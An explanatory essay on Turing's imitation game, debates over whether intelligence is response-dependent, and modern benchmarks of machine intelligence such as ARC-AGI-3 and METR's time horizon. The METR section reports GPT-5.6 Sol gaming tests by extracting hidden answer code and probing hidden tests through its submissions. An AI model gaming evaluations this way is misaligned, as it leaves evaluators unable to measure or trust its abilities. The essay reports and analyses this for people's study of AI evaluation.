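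In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) ask why the human players had to be weak. Strong players recognise familiar positions from memory, while weak players rely more on searching through possible moves, as the paper machine did. A weak player's moves are therefore easier to confuse with the machine's. A weak judge also fits Turing's later wish to keep experts out. Temtsin and Bartneck conclude that C's difficulty in telling the player from the machine does not establish that the machine is intelligent, and may instead show that a person concentrating on a rule-bound task behaves rather like a machine.

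### The jury in the 1952 broadcast

In 1952 Turing discussed thinking machines on BBC radio with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, and described a version of the test with a jury. Under the rules quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025), a "considerable proportion" of the jury must take the machine for a man, and the jurors must not be experts about machines. Turing also wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes meet a real man, to stop jurors from answering "machine" every time.

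Turing had a reason to distrust experts' verdicts. When a machine does something that people thought only humans could do, experts look at how it works, find the method "really rather base", and decline to call it thinking. Turing said that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey work", so one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. By that definition, making a thinking machine would mean making one that does interesting things without our really understanding how.

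It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this definition. He said only that one might be tempted by it, and earlier in the broadcast he had declined to define thinking at all. But he clearly believed that learning how a machine works can change our verdict on it, even when the machine has not changed.

### Red things and intelligent things

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if whether something has it depends on how certain observers respond to it in certain conditions. The general schema is:

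x is F if and only if observers O judge x to be F in conditions C.

The usual example is colour. On a response-dependent account, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. A ripe tomato in a dark cellar is still red, because it would look red to such people in daylight. A colour-blind person who can't tell the tomato from its leaves is mistaken, because redness depends on how things look to people with normal sight and not on what any single observer says.

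Wheeler explains that "judge" here covers many responses, including sensations and feelings. He adds that defenders of such accounts usually hold that the schema is true a priori, meaning that anyone who understands the concept F can know it without experiments. They must also choose O and C carefully. The philosopher Crispin Wright warned against "whatever-it-takes" versions. If O means "people who are right about F" and C means "conditions in which they get it right", the schema is true of every property, and we learn nothing about any of them from it.

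Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, applies this approach to Turing. In the terms used here, the criterion that she attributes to him is:

a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, in an unrestricted imitation game, it appears intelligent to an average judge.

The criterion uses "if", not "if and only if", because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the test. "In the actual world" excludes machines that we can describe but could not exist, such as Block's lookup-table machine. "Unrestricted" excludes narrow contests like the chess game of 1948, since the judge must be free to raise almost any subject. "Average" excludes judges who are experts on machines. Proudfoot also requires the machine to fool judges at least as often as the man does in Turing's original game with a man and a woman.

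The judge in this game only has to say which witness is human, not whether either is intelligent. She might mistake the machine for the human while thinking both stupid, or identify the machine correctly because its answers were too brilliant. Wheeler suggests that, within the game, "appears intelligent" means that the machine reaches the required rate of mistaken identifications. This makes the criterion precise, but it assumes that judges who take a witness for human also think it is intelligent. They usually would, since they think people are intelligent, but a witness can still seem human to a judge without seeming intelligent.

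### Whether Turing held this view

Proudfoot argues mainly from the design of the game. A behaviourist who wanted to know what a machine can do would give it a series of tasks. That test would not need a hidden human or any deception by the machine, and a gullible judge would only spoil the measurement. Building the test around the judge makes sense if the judge's reaction is part of what makes the machine intelligent.

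*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) offers another explanation of the design and argues that Turing was making concessions to his critics. He was content to use chess until opponents dismissed it as bound by rules. Jefferson and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi then demanded that a machine master human language, so Turing put conversation into the test. On this account, the design reflects what his opponents would accept as a fair contest more than what he thought intelligence was.

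Proudfoot finds a similar pattern in Turing's answer to Lovelace's remark that a machine can't originate anything. Turing asked instead whether machines can surprise us. Not every surprise counts, and he admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had calculated hastily. But if a machine learned from a teacher who didn't know its inner workings, and then did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that it had originated something. Here too, the verdict depends on how an observer who doesn't know too much reacts in suitable conditions.

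The philosopher Peter Millican reads the word "emotional" differently, as Turing's warning about a prejudice we should try to overcome. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, replies that Turing used the word in three ways. An emotional objection is one that no argument could change, emotional communication means training a machine with signals for pleasure and pain, and an emotional concept is one whose application depends partly on our responses. So we can't infer from the word alone that Turing thought our judgements of intelligence were irrational. She adds that Millican's reading is hard to reconcile with the imitation game, in which the machine does well precisely when the judge imagines intelligence in it.

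Millican also suggests that Turing may have written carelessly. Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, said that Turing intended the 1950 paper more as propaganda than as a serious contribution to philosophy. Proudfoot answers that the 1948 report, which Turing wrote for the managers of a government laboratory, can't be dismissed in this way. The report shows that he thought the observer's state of mind influences the verdict. Whether he thought it also helps make something intelligent is less clear, because he wrote about when we "regard" something as intelligent. Wheeler suggests that one way to reach a response-dependent account is to read this as "rightly regard", which he finds reasonable, although Turing did not write "rightly".

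### Wheeler's two models

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing held a response-dependent view, but thinks Proudfoot is wrong about which kind. He distinguishes two models of how a response relates to a property.

On the transparency model, having the property is just producing the response. To be red is just to look red to the right people in the right light. On the reference-fixing model, the response only helps us pick out what we are talking about. People first recognised water as a colourless, tasteless liquid that feels wet. They assumed it had some underlying nature, which chemists later found to be H2O, and this nature now determines what counts as water.

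A thing's underlying nature can differ from how it seems to observers. Wheeler repeats Wright's example of a tiny sample of H2O in Siberia that never looks or feels like water to anyone, and says we would still call it water. Fool's gold is the opposite case, since it looks like gold but isn't gold.

On the reference-fixing model, a judge who takes a machine for human provisionally adds it to the class of intelligent things, presuming that it shares whatever underlying nature makes things intelligent. Wheeler takes this nature to be a computational profile, a way of processing information that brains and computers could share despite being made of different materials. If someone later opened the machine and found the wrong profile, we could withdraw the verdict.

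Proudfoot declines to choose between the models. She thinks it is anachronistic to ask whether Turing was describing the concept of intelligence or the property, and says his remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that a single concept can't be both transparent and opaque, and that in practice she has already chosen transparency. Proudfoot holds that no facts about a machine's inner computation could show that it is intelligent, just as facts about radiation alone could not make an object red. She also says that, if Turing is right, there is no "intrinsic" thinking, and that the brain is computational but the mind is not. On the reference-fixing model, by contrast, a machine's inner computation could be excellent evidence of intelligence, just as finding H2O in a bottle is excellent evidence of water.

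Wheeler thinks the transparency model has several problems. One is that it poorly explains how an expert can be mistaken about a machine's intelligence. Turing believed that an expert can be wrong when she refuses to call any machine intelligent because she understands its program. On the transparency model, she is wrong simply because she disagrees with people who know less about machines. The reference-fixing model better explains her mistake as a failure to recognise that the machine has the right underlying nature.

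Another problem is circularity. We can explain redness by observers' sensations without supposing that the observers are red. But a judge uses her own intelligence to decide whether a machine is intelligent, so the explanation relies on what it is supposed to explain. If she is intelligent because she would seem so to another judge, we can ask the same question about the other judge. Wheeler calls this a threat but does not claim it is fatal. Proudfoot could answer that her criterion applies only to computers and that people are intelligent for some other reason. But we would then want to know what that reason is and why it shouldn't apply to computers too.

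The transparency model also rules out rejecting a machine because of how it works. Suppose engineers really built a machine that passed by a trick. If seeming intelligent in the game is all there is to being intelligent, discovering the trick could not change the verdict. The phrase "in the actual world" would no longer help, because this machine would exist.

Wheeler's model depends on the large assumption that intelligent things share a computational nature. They may not, just as the things people called jade turned out to be two different minerals. If intelligence is like jade, a judge's verdict may not identify a single nature, and opening the machine will not settle the question. The model is also close to the inductive reading, since both allow us to withdraw a verdict when we learn more. Wheeler thinks his view better explains why Turing gave the judge such a central part. Proudfoot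 mentioned Wheeler's criticism in 2022 and promised to answer it in a later paper.

### Whether public opinion could make a machine intelligent

If intelligence depends on how people respond, it may seem that a machine could become intelligent because people changed their minds about it. Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding something like this view. He argues that for Turing a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as a potentially intelligent entity, and that the imitation game was meant to help bring about this perception.

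Proudfoot rejects Danziger's interpretation. Turing wrote in 1950 that it would be absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll. In a 1951 lecture, he called it a commonplace that nobody can make a machine that thinks, and then questioned it. He also expected people to stop counting a task as thinking once a machine had done it, so he could hardly have relied on a machine's success to persuade them.

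A poll and an imitation game also collect different responses. Most people who answer a poll about a machine's intelligence have probably never put questions to the machine. Polling them is like asking people the colour of a car they haven't seen, when we could show it to them in daylight.

But average judges can change too. Suppose a program fools them as often as required in 2025. Ten years later, everyone has learned at school to recognise its habits, and judges identify it at once. The program hasn't changed, yet Proudfoot's criterion no longer gives us the same reason to call it intelligent. If being intelligent is just seeming intelligent, we can hardly avoid saying that the program has become less intelligent.

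Philosophers who give response-dependent accounts of colour can deal with such changes. If a disease made tomatoes look grey to everyone, we could still call them red, because we use "red" for things that look red to people as they actually are now. A defender of Proudfoot could similarly use the judges of a particular year as a permanent standard. This would keep the verdict stable, but she would have to say which year. Turing predicted that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, so judges from 1950 and 2000 might well have reacted differently to the same machine.

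On the reference-fixing model, a change in the judges may affect which machines we call intelligent, but it does not affect which machines are intelligent, just as a change in people's ability to recognise gold does not affect what is gold.

### Whether a judge could be fooled about intelligence

Judges can be fooled, and the machine's task in the game is to make them mistake it for a human. A judge who makes that mistake is wrong about what the witness is, but may still be right that it is intelligent. Similarly, if a foreign spy convinces you that he grew up in your town, you may still be right that he is clever.

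A machine that seems intelligent only because it exploits a weakness in its judges is a harder case. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, Gonçalves argued that if Proudfoot were right about Turing's criterion, engineers would do best to build a machine "simply to deceive", and chatbots with stored remarks would do well. He also called an emotional concept "mathematically empty", because it does not help anyone build an intelligent machine.

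Proudfoot replies that engineers can use a test to check whether they have succeeded, even if it doesn't show them how to build something. She sees no reason to think that a machine designed only to deceive would do better than other machines. The game also has features that make deception harder. Judges in early competitions were very suspicious, because mistaking a machine for a human embarrassed them. And when a judge compares two witnesses, any tendency to see a mind behind words should help the human as much as the machine.

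This last defence works only if the tendency affects both witnesses equally, because the comparison does not cancel out an advantage that only one of them has. An engineer could design a machine to encourage the tendency by being warm, hesitating at the right moments and mentioning its childhood, while the human witness simply answers the questions.

Critics also call Proudfoot's criterion subjective, and she answers that the word has more than one meaning. On her view, intelligence depends on minds, so judgements about it are subjective in that sense. But they can still be objective in the sense of being free from personal bias, and a test can be designed to remove such bias. Similarly, people can check carefully whether a paint is red even if redness depends on human eyes.

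Gonçalves later argued that Turing knew how easily people imagine intelligence in machines and excluded machines built merely to trick them. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that choosing a machine's learning experiences so that they automatically gave it a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. That condition is too strong, because Turing's 1950 prediction was about computers programmed to play the imitation game well, and he expected such a machine to make deliberate mistakes to confuse the judge.

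Turing seemed to think, though, that some ways of producing a good impression don't count. If so, the impression isn't enough, and we also have to know something about where the machine's answers come from. This fits Wheeler's interpretation better than Proudfoot's. A machine that passed by trickery would seem intelligent without being intelligent, and its judges would have made an understandable mistake.

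### Who should be the judge

Gonçalves gives two reasons for choosing an average judge, though the choice looks arbitrary. First, experts tend to explain intelligence away, whereas easily fooled people have the opposite bias. Second, if ordinary people could no longer tell the machine from a human, this would show that public perception of machines had changed, a change that experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

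The first reason assumes that experts are wrong when they explain a machine's intelligence away. To know that, we need a way to tell whether the machine is intelligent that does not depend on who the judges are. With colour, we have a good reason to prefer judges with normal sight, because they can see differences that colour-blind people miss. Experts on machines, however, are excluded because they see more than the average judge.

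Knowing how something works is not in itself a reason to deny that it is intelligent. A neuroscientist who could trace every cause and effect in your brain while you planned a holiday could not conclude from this that you weren't thinking. An expert who denies that a machine is intelligent only because she can predict it makes the same mistake. But we should take her objection seriously if she has a better reason, such as knowing that the machine's impressive answer was copied from a file.

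The best defence of average judges is the comparison with jokes. A professional comedian who knows how every joke works may no longer laugh at any of them, but we don't conclude that nothing is funny, because "funny" describes what amuses ordinary people. If "intelligent" also describes how things strike ordinary people, experts have no special authority over it. But most people who call a colleague intelligent also mean to say what she can do, and they would normally accept correction on that from someone who knew more.

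Kabbach answers a related worry, that the result depends too much on how clever or gullible a particular judge is, by pointing out that Turing's test is statistical. In 1950 Turing imagined compiling statistics on how often a number of interrogators were right, and his 1952 version used a jury. Turing's "average interrogator" can therefore mean the average of many people's judgements, as well as a person without special knowledge. The machine meets several judges, and each judge takes part in several conversations, so no single observer decides the result.

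Kabbach traces this method to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer of the nineteenth century. Astronomers knew that each measurement of a star's position contains some error, so they took many and used the average. Quetelet applied the same method to people. If judges' errors are independent of each other, a larger jury gives a more exact result. When the true chance of picking the machine as the human is 50%, the typical error in the average over n independent games is

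√(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

which is 5 percentage points for 100 games and 1 point for 2,500 games.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share. Suppose fluent writing impresses them all so much that a machine's result rises from 50% to 65%. After 2,500 games, the average will almost certainly be within a few points of 65%, so it will still include the effect of their bias.

The average also depends on who is on the jury. Kabbach gives an example from an online forum for programmers, where someone proposed exposing machines by mentioning "that September 11th thing", which a human would supposedly understand. Another user replied that perhaps 70% of people on Earth wouldn't get the reference. Kabbach worries that tests will mostly use people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, as psychology experiments often do, and will then treat what is normal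 for these people as normal for all humans.

He also imagines judges who know no English and must compare people with machines that write only in English. The judges would have to guess, so any machine would score exactly 50% and pass. Judges and witnesses therefore need a shared language and much shared experience for the result to mean anything.

Using a jury makes the test less dependent on the oddities of one judge, but somebody still has to choose the population the jurors come from. If the test is only evidence of intelligence, this is a practical problem, because a badly chosen jury may give the wrong answer. The problem is more serious if the jury's response is what makes the machine intelligent. Two well-run juries from different societies could then reach opposite verdicts, and there might be no fact about the machine that made one of them right.

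### Dennett's intentional stance

In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett proposed a way to connect minds with observers without requiring a jury. In what he called the intentional strategy, or intentional stance, you treat a thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

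You can predict a chess program's next move, for example, by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then looking for the best move. This is much easier than working the move out from the program's code, which would take a very long time, or from the electric currents in the computer, which would be hopeless. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if its behaviour is "reliably predictable" in this way, and that having beliefs is nothing more than this.

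Wheeler says it is tempting to see this as a response-dependent account, because what counts as a believer depends on whether we find its behaviour predictable when we attribute beliefs to it. But the response that matters is different from the one in Proudfoot's criterion. A machine that impresses its judges may still behave in ways they don't predict. Someone who believes that a chatbot remembers yesterday's conversation will expect it to mention what she told it, and she will soon find out if it can't. The strategy can also work for someone who doesn't feel that she has met a mind.

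Turing's and Dennett's views on prediction need not conflict, because they had different kinds of prediction in mind. Turing thought that we are less likely to see intelligence in a machine if we have found out its rules and can predict it from them. Dennett thought that something is a believer if we can predict it by working out what it would be sensible for it to do. A chess program can be predictable in both ways. On Dennett's view, then, an expert who can calculate each move from the code has not shown that the program has no beliefs, so there is no need to exclude experts from the jury.

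The intentional stance is less useful for measuring intelligence. It works, in a small way, even for a thermostat, whose behaviour we can predict by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett accepted that a thermostat has very simple beliefs, but nobody would call it intelligent. To judge how intelligent something is, we also have to ask how many different situations the predictions cover and how difficult it is to act sensibly in them.

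## Which behaviours to look for

In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat the two best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could decode difficult clues on all sorts of subjects, and some people at IBM thought it would soon be able to do much of a doctor's work. In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, the philosopher Susan Sterrett explains that they had overlooked how much easier Watson's task was than answering whatever question someone might ask. More than 95% of the correct answers on the show were titles of Wikipedia articles, so Watson mostly had to find the right title. Its designers had noticed this and used it, and Watson had Wikipedia's text to draw on. In medicine, Watson was far less successful than customers had expected from its quiz answers.

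Watson won partly by using a shortcut, a way to produce an impressive behaviour without most of the ability it suggests. If a shortcut exists for some behaviour, unintelligent machines can show that behaviour too, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. So for each behaviour, a tester has to ask which shortcuts could produce it and how to rule them out.

### Open-ended conversation

Descartes and Turing both chose conversation because the questioner can take it anywhere, so nobody can prepare for all of it. But people don't need to think hard about much of what they say. Sterrett calls many of our everyday remarks machine-like because we make them out of habit or convention. "Fine, thanks, and you?" is a suitable reply whether or not the speaker was listening. A program with enough such phrases and a few ways to change the subject can get through a lot of small talk.

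A judge can keep a witness from relying on stock phrases by making each question depend on earlier answers. For example, she might ask the witness to plan a dinner for a vegetarian, a guest with a nut allergy and a child who eats only white food, then say that the vegetarian has cancelled and ask which of the planned dishes to change.

The leading language models answer such questions easily, and in short games judges often take them for human. Sceptics reply that the models use another unintelligent process, predicting from an enormous amount of text how people usually continue a conversation. But the two sides disagree about whether a machine that predicts this well is intelligent, so the sceptics can't just assume that it isn't. Conversation is also no longer much use for telling the leading models apart, since nearly all of them are good at it.

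### Replacing a habitual response

In *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (1999), Sterrett proposed that a machine gives evidence of intelligence when, in an unfamiliar situation, it holds back a habitual response that would be wrong and produces a better one.

A tester can turn a well-known riddle into a test of this kind. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The tester rewrites the story so that the father survives and is explicitly identified as the surgeon, then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A system trained on thousands of copies of the original riddle will tend to answer "his mother". If it follows the rewritten story and answers "his father", it has overridden that habit.

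A system that had never encountered the riddle would also say "his father", because it would have no habit to override. The tester should therefore ask the original riddle too, and look for a system that gets both versions right. Engineers can also train a system on altered riddles until it looks for alterations out of habit, so the tester needs alterations that nobody has published. The criterion is laborious to use because the tester has to know the system's habits before she can design the test.

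The criterion has the advantage of not depending on one theory of the mind. In *Too many instincts*, Sterrett (2002) compares Descartes, Hume, Darwin and William James, who disagreed about which creatures are intelligent and how reason relates to instinct. She argues that all four would have accepted behaviour that meets the criterion as evidence of intelligence.

Sterrett found the idea in the first version of Turing's game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. His ordinary replies might give him away, so he has to notice which ones would and invent others. She compares this with the television game *To Tell the Truth*, in which impostors claim to be a guest with an unusual life. In one episode, a panellist asked a man posing as a professional sponge diver to name his most dangerous enemy under water. "Our carelessness," he said. When the panellist pressed him to name a living thing, he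 mentioned sharks and barracuda but said that nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found this answer "laughably desperate", but three of the four panellists voted for him. He knew what the panel was likely to believe about the sea, even though he knew little about diving.

Sterrett recommends giving a machine the man's part and comparing how often the man and the machine are taken for the woman. If the man succeeds in 1% of games and the machine in 3%, the machine has done better, although both did badly. A sharp judge makes the task harder for both, so the result depends less on the judge's skill than it does in the usual game, where only the machine has to pretend. However, pretending to be a woman may be a different task for a language model than for a man. The model has learned from text by both sexes, so it may have no habit of answering like a man to suppress. Sterrett says the test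 doesn't have to be about gender, and another kind of impersonation would probably be better for a language model.

The evidence on how well current systems meet the criterion is mixed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a 2025 study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a verdict. The models tended to give a confident verdict anyway, even when they received text describing the matter as uncertain. Another 2025 study found that models still answered medical questions accurately when important information was missing, which suggests that they were not relying on that information. Both studies used models that are now old. The best recent evidence that a system can change its approach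 when needed comes from puzzles that test learning.

### Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

A system may do a task well because it learns quickly or because it has had an enormous amount of practice. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzles, argued in 2019 that success on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) measures skill, not intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view, a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. He thought a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill it doesn't yet have.

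ARC-AGI-3, the third set of puzzles in the series, consists of small games without instructions. The player takes actions in a simple abstract scene and sees what changes. It has to work out what the controls do, how objects behave and even what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The early games had eight to ten levels each, and every level introduced something new, so a method that worked on one level could fail on the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, explains that the games assume only very basic knowledge and that people can solve all of them. To find out how efficiently people play, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

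A simple way to win such games is to try everything. A program can record each scene it has reached and which action led where, then work through the actions it hasn't tried. A 2025 preview of the benchmark allowed long searches of this kind. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that entries could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, and that the number of actions served only to break ties. The best AI entry in the preview was a fairly simple system that learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), while most of the roughly 1,200 human players succeeded.

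The scoring rules for the full benchmark make this kind of search nearly worthless. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, they compare the number of actions a machine takes on each level with a human baseline and square the result:

level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

The highest possible score for a level is 115%. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a machine that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 200 actions scores only 1%. A low total can mean that a machine completed few levels, or that it completed many but used far more actions than the human baseline.

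When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes back its moves and determines what it can remember between turns. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

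Memory mattered more than the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had complained about the restriction in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its record.

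The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, because the human players remembered their reasoning between moves. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

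Astra got these scores without trying everything. ARC Prize found that it wrote itself notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run programs, it started on a maze with guards by writing a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to what Sterrett's criterion requires, since Astra kept changing a method that was no longer enough.

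This is strong evidence that Astra learns efficiently in games of this kind. But an outsider can't easily tell how much practice with similar games went into its training, so Chollet's worry that skill may come from extensive training still applies. ARC Prize also notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

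### Carrying a long task through obstacles

Long tasks are hard because small mistakes accumulate. Suppose a system has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that would ruin the task, and it never corrects its mistakes. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of finishing a 500-step task is less than 1%. To finish long tasks reliably, a system must either be extremely accurate or notice its mistakes and recover from them.

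Completing a long task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, though. A dishwasher goes through a long sequence of steps without any intelligence, and a computer can copy out a telephone directory, which would take a person weeks. The task needs obstacles that the designers didn't foresee, and overcoming them should take more than repeated attempts. The tester also has to watch for people who help the machine by breaking the task into easy pieces or pointing out errors.

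The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

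In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it put code into its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

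METR had to decide how to treat these attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that take people eight hours. It solves five honestly, cheats successfully on three and fails two. On ten 16-hour tasks, it solves two honestly, cheats successfully on five and fails three. The table shows how the decision affects the result in this example and in METR's measurements.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on 8-hour tasks (invented) | Success on 16-hour tasks (invented) | Time horizon (invented) | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
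|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 | Between 8 and 16 hours | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Over 16 hours | Over 270 hours |

All three estimates for Sol come from the same behaviour, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It could also overestimate the model if Sol tended to cheat when it couldn't find an honest solution. The figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores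 and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

How to count a stolen answer depends on what the tester wants to know. It is no evidence that the model can write a certain kind of program, but finding a hole in the test is some evidence that the model is resourceful, and may even be harder than the task. A tester who wants to measure resourcefulness should report such cases separately from the successes. She also needs to give the model clear instructions, because METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompts can change how often a model cheats.

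### Producing a result nobody had

A new mathematical proof avoids two problems with other tests of machine intelligence. The machine can't have copied the proof, since none existed, and mathematicians can check it without judging how intelligent the machine seems. If many experts have tried and failed to solve the problem, their failures also suggest that no easy method works.

But people or machines can sometimes find new results by search or by making many attempts. A computer that tests one large number after another may find a prime nobody has seen before, without any new idea. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but the ideas were theirs. The number of attempts matters too. If a system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving an open problem by blindly combining known methods,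 and its owners try it on 1,000 such problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The owners will announce the success and may not mention the failures.

Several language models have produced new mathematics by solving problems from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are not very impressed. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these solutions mainly reflect a machine's ability to search and recombine existing techniques quickly, and add that some Erdős problems remained open because few people had worked on them.

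A stronger case would be the cycle double cover conjecture, the idea that in any network where removing a single link never splits the network, you can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has solved this problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. If an independent check confirms the proof and shows that no person supplied the main idea, the result will be much harder to explain as the lucky product of an easy search.

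The complaint about recombining known techniques would also apply to most human mathematicians, who rarely invent a wholly new method. It may partly reflect the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. But the complaint limits what we can conclude from a proof. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not entitle us to assume broad abilities beyond it. A machine could therefore prove an important theorem and still be very bad at planning a dinner. The paper also argues that strange mistakes do not by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence.

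### The claim that current models already qualify

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for breadth of ability rather than one decisive feat. They started from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought it still clear that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Like Turing in his answer to Jefferson, they argued that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do.

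They credit the leading models with two of their three levels of evidence, adequate conversation and expert performance. Johnson notes that expert performance includes competent practical and creative reasoning. They do not require the third level, revolutionary scientific discoveries, because very few people make them and we do not call the rest unintelligent.

They also argue that general intelligence does not require:

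- **perfection**, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields;
- **universality**, because nobody can do every cognitive task;
- **human-likeness**, because the human brain is only one possible design for a mind;
- **superhuman ability**, because people have general intelligence without it.

Leaving these things out is reasonable and answers many common objections. Occasionally inventing a fact does not make a model unintelligent, since people have false memories. But leaving out human-likeness creates a problem for the definition. In a discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling a body is one of our cognitive abilities, the definition seems to include it. Chen and colleagues, who mention Stephen Hawking, could reply that a paralysed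 physicist is still intelligent, but they would then need to say which human abilities matter. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) concludes more generally that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

In their comment, Chen and colleagues also say that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare current models, which mostly act only when a user gives them a task, to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that always answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly, and he thinks the comment dismisses this possibility without much argument. Forming goals within a task is different from starting a project that nobody asked for. A player of ARC-AGI-3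 has to work out the goal without being told it, and this does seem to take intelligence. But a brilliant employee may wait for instructions before starting a project, and a wind-up toy can move by itself without being intelligent. Chen and colleagues are therefore probably right about unprompted action, but this does not answer Conner's point about goals within a task.

The comment makes a similar argument about slow learning. Language models need far more text to learn to speak than a child hears, but the comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two play equally well, but if intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as Chollet thinks, the faster learner showed more of it. More test results won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what intelligence is. A critic quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs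 already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) adds that a person with a machine's memory, data and energy would be expected to do at least as well. He compares the claim of human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight.

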